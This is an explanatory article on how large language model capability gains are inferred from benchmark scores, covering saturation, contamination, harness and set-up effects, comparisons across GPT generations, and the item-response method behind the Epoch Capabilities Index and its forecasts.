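# Extrapolating the Capability Gains of Large Language Models from Benchmark Scores: How Fast Models Improve and How Reliable the Estimates Are

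## What is a benchmark score, and what does it take to extrapolate from one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Much of the public evidence on how capable large language models are, and how fast they are improving, consists of benchmark scores. People also base larger claims on these scores, such as that a new model has reached the level of a graduate student or that some profession will soon face competition from software. These claims extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones, so they need support beyond the score itself.

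### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) is. To produce text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back into the network. *Conceptual Model Interpreter for Large Language Models* (2023) describes this loop for the GPT models. "Large" refers to the network's number of parameters, or adjustable values. The largest version of GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

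GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer" and is the name of a series of OpenAI models. The transformer is the network design. According to the review *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), pre-training adjusts the network on large amounts of text until it predicts the next word well, and a shorter second stage, fine-tuning, then fits it to a particular use. For GPT-4, fine-tuning used human feedback about the model's answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Fine-tuning made the model better at giving users what they wanted, but on multiple-choice exams the model scored equally well, on average, before and after.

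GPT-3.5 powered the first ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The newest models in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). These numbers are product names, so the steps from 3 to 4 and from 5 to 6 need not be equal by any measure. One of the larger changes came outside this numbering.

That change was the reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Earlier chat models usually started on the answer at once. An experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows how much written reasoning can matter. Models received a list pairing common words with whole numbers,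 then had to give the running total as words were named one after another. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100.

An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. The surrounding software, often called a scaffold or harness, passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser or a command line, returns the result to the model as new text, and repeats. An agent's early mistake may spoil everything it does afterwards, rather than just one answer as with a chat model. Most current frontier models (those among the most capable when released) reason at length and can also run as agents, so developers now test them in both ways.

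### How answers become a score

For several years, one of the most cited tests of language models was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, collected from free online sources such as practice exams. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but subtracting 25 from 100 gives the wrong option, 75. The evaluator places up to five solved examples before the question, ends the text with "Answer:", and checks how probable the model makes each of the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

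An agent task has no answer letter to match. In one task used by the research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and described by Lee, the agent receives a Python program that replays past trades. It must make the program faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, while preserving everything the program already does. The task takes human programmers about eight hours. A grader can run the finished program to check whether it still gives the right results and whether it is faster.

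Many agent benchmarks grade by a fixed rule of this sort, including SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs, and OSWorld, which consists of tasks on an ordinary computer. The rule gives the same result every time, but someone still has to show that satisfying it means doing the task well. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found no assessment of this link that would justify treating a score of 82% as 82% of the intended capability.

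Scores also depend heavily on the set-up, including the wording of the prompt, the scaffold and the computing power spent on each answer, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser under a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. A score therefore describes a model together with its set-up, and a comparison between two models is only clean if the set-up stayed the same.

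### Chance level, ceiling, saturation and contamination

The chance level of a test is the score that random guessing would earn, which is 25% when each question has four options. Scores near that level don't show differences in ability between models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, although the largest of them had almost five times as many parameters as the smallest. The full-sized version scored 43.9%. On most agent tasks the chance level is practically zero, since random commands won't, for example, make a program run faster.

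The ceiling, at the other end, is the highest score a model can reach by doing the tasks properly, and it is often below 100%. Lee points out that around 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. A perfect score may also be impossible in the browser test, because some of the flaws may not allow the attack the test requires.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. MMLU's creators expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". Two and a half years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and since 2024 frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Developers have mostly stopped publishing MMLU scores, although *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) rightly warns that a missing score does not prove saturation,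 since a developer may omit a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has reached the same condition. The six models that OpenAI compares on it score from 92.6% to 96.0%. By the standard formula for sampling error, two scores that high on a 200-question test would have to differ by about 4.5 points to be significantly different at the usual 95% level. On some tests, scores jump almost straight past the useful middle range. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out how to succeed in it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, though with two harness settings changed. The gain is clearly very large, but the test cannot measure how far Astra's ability extends past the top of the scale.

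For each of 60 text benchmarks, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that measurement noise would produce. On 29 of them, the leading models' scores were so close that the researchers rated saturation high or very high. Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect if noise is part of the problem. The index measures only how close the top scores are, so some of the 29 may be tests on which all the leading models are stuck at a middling score. The researchers call this stagnation, which a new kind of model can end.

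Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can let a model answer from memory questions that were meant to require reasoning. This can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the internet and many benchmarks are public. For example, while checking GPT-4, OpenAI found that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally been included in the training data, and dropped the benchmark from its results.

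### One set of scores, several rates

Suppose three successive models of one family, A, B and C, score 50%, 75% and 87.5% on the same test. Whether progress has slowed depends on which quantity one tracks.

| Quantity | A | B | C | A to B | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | +25 points | +12.5 points |
| Error rate | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | halved | halved |
| Log-odds of a correct answer | 0 | 1.10 | 1.95 | +1.10 | +0.85 |
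| Steps in a row at 50% success | 1 | 2.4 | 5.2 | × 2.4 | × 2.2 |
| Distance from a ceiling of 93% | 43 points | 18 points | 5.5 points | ÷ 2.4 | ÷ 3.3 |

The second gain is half the first in percentage points, which makes progress look as if it is running out, but each model also makes half as many mistakes as the one before. A third measure is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, ln(p / (1 − p)). Statisticians often use it for test results because it has no upper limit. The ratios here are 1, 3 and 7, so the log-odds rise by 1.10 and then by 0.85, which is a mild slowdown.

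The row on steps comes from a formula that Sinha and colleagues use to argue that small gains in accuracy can conceal large gains in usefulness. If a model gets each step of a long task right with probability p, and any single error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task it can complete with success rate s is therefore H = ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, the three models manage about 1, 2.4 and 5.2 steps, so the length more than doubles each time. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves. The researchers' own experiments contradicted the first assumption, since models without written reasoning grew less accurate as their earlier mistakes accumulated in the text. The formula illustrates how gains compound and should not be used to forecast a particular model's performance.

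The last row assumes that 7% of the questions are faulty, which lowers the ceiling and leaves C only 5.5 points to gain. With that ceiling, the remaining gap shrank faster at the second step than at the first, so the same three scores look like acceleration.

All of these readings are arithmetically correct, and the error rate and the log-odds predict nearly the same next score. Another halving of the error rate gives 93.75%, and another rise of 0.85 in the log-odds gives about 94%. A straight line in points fails, because another average gain would put the next model at 106%. How much better a model at 94% would be than one at 87.5% depends on the use. The error rate suits someone who has to find and repair every mistake, while points are enough for someone who wants to know how many more exam questions the model can answer.

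The example also needs dates, because we can't calculate a rate of improvement without them. If B appeared twelve months after A, and C only five months after B, then even the gain in points per month rose, from 2.1 to 2.5.

### From a score to a claim about work

Predicting from benchmark scores that language models will be able to do a paralegal's job by 2029 requires four inferences: from a score to an ability, from past abilities to a rate of improvement, from that rate to a future ability, and from that ability to competence at work.

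The inference from a score to an ability can fail because the questions leaked into the training data or because they test a narrower skill than the benchmark's name suggests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions under which a score reliably predicts performance on further questions of the same kind: the test data are independent of the model, the questions are a fair random sample, and there are enough of them. Even when all three hold, the score supports conclusions only about more questions from the same source. Calling the result "legal reasoning" requires a further argument, because the same right answers fit the description "answers legal questions when given the relevant text" equally well, as Reynolds (2026) observes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. The two descriptions imply different performance when the job requires finding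 current law. Claims that a model has gained some number of IQ points make the same inference from score to ability, using a unit designed for people.

A rate of improvement is meaningful only if scores are comparable over time, which requires that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability and that the measure stays the same. Leading benchmarks tend to saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), so any longer series has to combine several tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating a single score from many benchmarks. METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, rather than as a percentage.

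Projecting the past rate of improvement forward fails if the source of the gains, such as growing computing power or a new training method, stops producing them or is replaced by a faster one. A good fit to past scores doesn't rule this out, because the same scores can fit both a trend that will continue and one that is about to change.

A model may have the ability a benchmark tests and still not be competent at a job that involves things the benchmark left out. Benchmark tasks are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee notes that office tasks are connected to other tasks and involve other people, that goals shift during the work, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well.

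Good evidence for each inference is not enough. Reynolds shows that the conclusion of one study must also be the premise of the next, about the same system, kind of case and outcome. For example, a benchmark may test a model on its own, on legal texts supplied with the question, while a law firm's trial may test memos drafted by a product that uses that model and a search tool, and then corrected by a lawyer. Both studies can be sound without the first supporting the second. Vendors of legal-research software advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented statements or sources) based on how they had built them, but a preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

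## How much did each GPT generation improve on the one before?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with many smaller releases in between. No benchmark covers the whole series, and GPT-2 is older than every test in the table below. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of scores, notes that GPT-2 could attempt tasks without special training for each one, but its results were not yet competitive.

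The table compares each generation with the one before it on benchmarks for which both have scores. HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, SWE-bench Verified of software repairs, and FrontierMath Tier 4 of very hard mathematics problems. Several older scores come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article that disputed the idea of a slowdown after GPT-5. OpenAI reported most of the 2026 scores itself, in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra. One score comes from Vals AI, which tests models independently. The GPT-6 result on ARC-AGI-3 comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test. The last row is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI now computes from more than 50 benchmarks.

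| Test | GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-3.5 (Nov 2022) | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | Who measured or collected the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | – | 86.4% | – | – | – | – | Hendrycks and colleagues (GPT-3), OpenAI (GPT-4) |
| HumanEval | 0% | – | 67% | 93.4% | – | – | – | Collected by Obsolete |
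| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | 2.8% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 96.2% | – | Obsolete (GPT-4), OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.5), Vals AI (GPT-5.6), the last three collected by Kaliaperumal |
| GPQA Diamond | – | – | – | – | 93.6% | 94.6% | 96.0% | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | – | – | – | – | 72.5% | 83.0% | 97.6% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | – | – | – | – | 0.4% | 7.8% | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
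| ECI (points) | – | 113 | 126 | 150 | 159 | 161 | 166 | Epoch AI |

A dash marks a score that these sources do not report. The SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-4 is from GPT-4 Turbo, released in late 2023, and the ECI score for GPT-3.5 is from a June 2023 version. Epoch AI recalculates the ECI from time to time, and the calculation that gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 also raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 161 to 162.

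The scores run diagonally across the table because each test is useful only for a few neighbouring models. GPT-3 solved nothing on HumanEval, and GPT-4 Turbo solved almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, most tests on which GPT-3 earned a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 appeared. The reasoning model o3 scored 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval. Testers also seldom run old models on new tests. The Obsolete article found a GPT-4 score for only one of the eight main tests in a then-current composite, and that score belonged to a later version of the model. Even neighbouring models can lack a common score. OpenAI reports 57.2% with tools for GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but reports no score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

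The measured gain from one generation to the next depends heavily on the test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench. Astra's results are also uneven across Epoch AI's indices for single fields. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra and its predecessor the same score, 61, on its general index.

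### The leaps to GPT-4 and GPT-5 compared

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It picked benchmarks that researchers often cited in each period, preferring those on which the older model had struggled, and subtracted the older score from the newer one. Both gains were large, but this selection made large gains likely because a low starting score leaves more room to improve. Epoch AI calls the comparison subjective and percentage points an imperfect measure. For some benchmarks it had no score for the original GPT-4 and used a later version's score instead, which probably makes the gain to GPT-5 look too small.

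METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate allows comparison across a longer span of GPT models. *Obsolete* lists horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Obsolete interprets this as a relative slowdown, while noting that the second leap took 29 months and the first took 34. The slowdown disappears after adjusting for time. The first leap, a 36-fold increase, is about 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. The second, a 25-fold increase, is about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. The difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the view that GPT-5 fell behind the earlier pace.

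Many early ChatGPT users instead experienced the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when the horizon grew about eightfold within four months. GPT-4 scored 13 points higher on the ECI, and the 90% intervals (105 to 118 for GPT-3.5 and 121 to 130 for GPT-4) do not overlap. GPT-5 then added 24 points in 29 months, and GPT-6 Astra another 16 in 13 months. The public index does not include models from before 2023, so it cannot be used to compare these gains with GPT-3.

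Test scores also don't measure some of what changed between generations. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, as Obsolete notes, and people usually had to show it examples of what they wanted. OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3's successors to follow plain requests, which made ChatGPT possible. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the price of processing a million tokens fell from $37.50 to $3.44, and the longest input grew from 33,000 tokens to 400,000.

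### Why GPT-5 disappointed many users

On the day GPT-5 was released, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted a researcher who accepted that the model would be better but called it "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting". *New Scientist* wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown. The magazine's reporter, Alex Wilkins, later cited MMLU and HumanEval to Obsolete as examples of tests on which the jump had shrunk. But GPT-4 was already within seven points of the practical ceiling on MMLU, so no successor could have repeated the 42-point jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On HumanEval, GPT-5 gained 26 of the 33 points that were left.

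Nearly nine tenths of the 24-point gain on the ECI from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was publicly available before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI released o3-pro, which scores 147.5, in June 2025, and GPT-5, which scores 150, two months later. The improvement was therefore small for users who switched from o3-pro, but more than 20 points for those who switched from the late-2024 version of GPT-4o, which scores 129.

The name GPT-5 encouraged people to compare the model's release with GPT-4's. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have used the name for the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, which raised the best scores on some of the hardest tests by at least 10 percentage points. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations further by likening GPT-5 to an adviser with a doctorate in any subject.

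GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models with a router, software that decides which model answers each request. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed at launch, just after OpenAI had withdrawn its older models without notice. OpenAI soon restored the older models for paying users, but some early verdicts on GPT-5 may be based on answers from GPT-5's weaker models. Wildeford argues in *GPT-5* that everyday use is a poor test anyway, because typical requests are too easy to separate a good model from a great one.

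### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that the second-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. GPT-5 led for 61 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 is about seven weeks.

Epoch AI counts any difference in score as a change of leader. In its September 2026 data, Claude 3 Opus is 0.3 points above GPT-4, and the 90% intervals around the two scores are seven and nine points wide. The first models in that data with intervals entirely above GPT-4's are o1-preview and o1-mini, from September 2024. By that stricter standard, it took about 18 months for a model to clearly surpass GPT-4.

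The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two plausible explanations for GPT-4's long lead: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and competition has since become much fiercer. How long a model leads depends on when its rivals release their models as well as on its own ability, so GPT-5's 61-day lead is not evidence that it was a small improvement on GPT-4.

### How fast new tests saturate

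Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 30 percentage points in a year. On the computer-use test OSWorld, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Stanford HAI concludes that models now take months to saturate tests that were meant to last for years.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every frontier system it tested scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for longer. The best score in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison was 65.0%, by Claude Fable 5.1 with tools.

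Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, a language test from the late 2010s, could distinguish between models for about two years and MMLU for about four, and expects SWE-bench Verified to last two. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. Stanford HAI reports that performance on the same test rose from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline during 2025. The raw scores it lists for leading models late that year are about 76% and 77%, so the models had far more room to improve than "nearly 100%" suggests.

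### What makes two published scores incomparable

OpenAI has published results for GPT-5.6 Sol under several sets of conditions, so readers can see how much each set affects a single model's scores.

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could run Python code | BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | 70.6% | 83.4% |
| Time limit of six hours instead of two | ExploitGym (attacks on known software flaws) | 24.9% | 33.7% |
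| Four attempts instead of one | SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Four agents in parallel instead of one | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| A new version of the test | Terminal-Bench, 2.1 to 4.0 | 88.8% | 37.3% |

Some of these effects are as large as the gain from a new model. OpenAI reports that on ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost ten points above GPT-5.5's 15.1% under the two-hour limit, and gained another nine points when given six hours. OpenAI's summary table lists the six-hour score of 33.7% beside GPT-5.5's 15.1%, which makes the new model's gain look nearly twice as large as it was under the two-hour limit.

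Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and more effort usually uses more computing power. For the GPT-6 launch, OpenAI reported each model's best score at any effort, so two scores in the same row may come from different settings. The prompts also differ. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code and avoiding unnecessary files, and it mentions no other model in its note about them. It published no score without the instructions, so these results don't show how much they helped.

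Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, while Stanford HAI gives about 72.8% and Obsolete gives 65%. Stanford HAI also notes that independent testers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers had published. Kaliaperumal fits a trend to 14 SWE-bench Verified results and finds that the odds of solving a task grew about 5.8-fold a year. The fit mixes developers' scores with independent ones, so some of that growth could come from changes in who did the testing.

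A developer's figures may change after publication. TNW reports that a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of the GPT-6 launch page and found changes to five results. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. The first change alone would have doubled Astra's lead over it, from about 10 points to 20. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score, which would help whichever explanation is right.

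### One model on one test, from 17.5% to 99.9%

The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, not just on the share of games it solves. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

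In the standard harness, Astra's score fell from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% at low effort, then reached 62.7% at maximum effort. In the provider adapter, effort made little difference, and all six scores fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the difference using the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When it kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

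When OpenAI launched Astra, many outlets compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Of the 92-point gap that the outlets reported, 55 points came from the new model and 37 from the change of harness.

ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare companies, The Decoder reported. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its products use, because it trains its models to work with them. ARC Prize now publishes both results. A constant harness is safer for measuring progress between generations, though it can hide abilities that a newer model shows only with the features it was trained on. A better harness can also reveal what an older model could already do. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, a July 2026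 model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

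## How are scores from different tests combined into one measure?

No single test can track language models for long, because benchmarks saturate quickly and a test that is far from saturation may be too hard to distinguish between weaker models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an example of each problem. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense language understanding. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Averaging each model's available scores doesn't help, because a model tested mostly on easy benchmarks could then look better than a stronger one tested on hard benchmarks.

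Schools face a similar problem when students take different exams. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, addresses this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Suppose one class takes exams A and B, and another takes B and C. The results on B show how the two classes compare, which makes it possible to estimate how hard A is relative to C even though no student took both.

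The Rosetta Stone paper applies this idea to AI models and benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on its method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### How a score becomes an ability

The paper assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

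score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty should score σ(2), or 88%, and a model 1 unit below it should score σ(−1), or 27%. C − D can also be calculated from a score by dividing the score's log-odds by the slope, so a score of 88% on this benchmark puts a model 2 units above its difficulty.

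Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on A and 27% on B. Test B must be 3 units harder than test A. If a second model has taken only test B and scored 50%, its ability equals B's difficulty, so it should score σ(3), or 95%, on test A. This is how the method compares models that have never taken the same test.

A benchmark's slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points on the ECI scale should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Benchmarks with steep slopes separate similar models well, but progress on them looks sudden and they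 saturate quickly.

The paper's curve runs from 0% to 100%, which is a simplification because it leaves out the score expected from guessing and the ceiling below 100% that faulty questions create.

### Fitting the numbers and fixing the scale

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They used these scores to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few scores are a weak basis for comparing a model with the others.

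The fitting software starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Because it adjusts all the values together, a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Based on those two models' positions on both scales, one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, as Epoch AI's *FAQ*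 explains, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than a model at 150.

Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. Many benchmarks don't publish these, so the paper uses whole benchmark scores instead. This lets it cover more tests, but it makes the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information.

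Epoch AI now calculates the ECI with a Bayesian version of the statistical model, which gives a range of plausible values for each language model's ability instead of a single best fit. This version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A language model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since scores near the top or bottom of a test provide little information about ability.

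The intervals in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, which predate GPT-6 Astra, show how much the precision varies.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
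| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval partly because its score is close to GPT-5's, which is fixed by definition. The intervals for the best models are about six points wide, or roughly five months of progress at the recent rate. Claude Fable 5's lead of 1.4 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is much smaller than that width, so the data don't establish which was more capable.

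### The rate of improvement and the forecast

The Rosetta Stone paper found that ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that were the best available when released. This is about 13 points on the ECI scale, or about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. That comparison illustrates only the size of a year's progress, because OpenAI released the two models five months apart and GPT-4.5 was already behind the reasoning model o1. The yearly figure is also an average over a period in which the pace changed. Epoch AI later measured gains of 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

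The rate barely depends on which benchmarks are included. The researchers refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks, and the median rate was 0.54 units a year. The choice of period matters more, since adding about 100 older scores from 2019 to 2022 lowered the rate to 0.42.

Unlike the public ECI, the longer series can also be used to compare the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. By this measure the second step was over one and a half times as large as the first, contrary to many users' impressions. According to the paper, its estimates for the older models are especially unreliable because they rest on few scores.

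Part of the improvement came from training models with more computing power, and part from better algorithms. The researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family to see how much extra computing power improves ability. They estimate that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Because that range is wide, it is hard to say how much progress would slow if computing power stopped growing.

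Extending the trend for three years gives a frontier score of about 4.4 in October 2028. To make this number easier to interpret, the paper converts ability into METR's time horizon, using a formula fitted to models that have both measures:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's own measurement of two hours and 17 minutes. The paper forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Because the formula is exponential, an error of only 0.1 units in ability changes the predicted horizon by about 45%. The number of weeks also depends on how a week is defined. A score of 4.4 corresponds to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 weeks of 40 hours.

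The paper calls this a naive forecast. Slower growth in computing power could make it too high, and AI systems that speed up AI research could make it too low.

### How well the scores predict other results

The researchers also used the time horizon to check their ability scores. They fitted the conversion formula on about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for more, at 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a close fit is easy to get with so few. The combined score predicts performance on long software tasks better than most single tests do, although some agreement is likely anyway because both the combined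 score and the time horizon rise over time.

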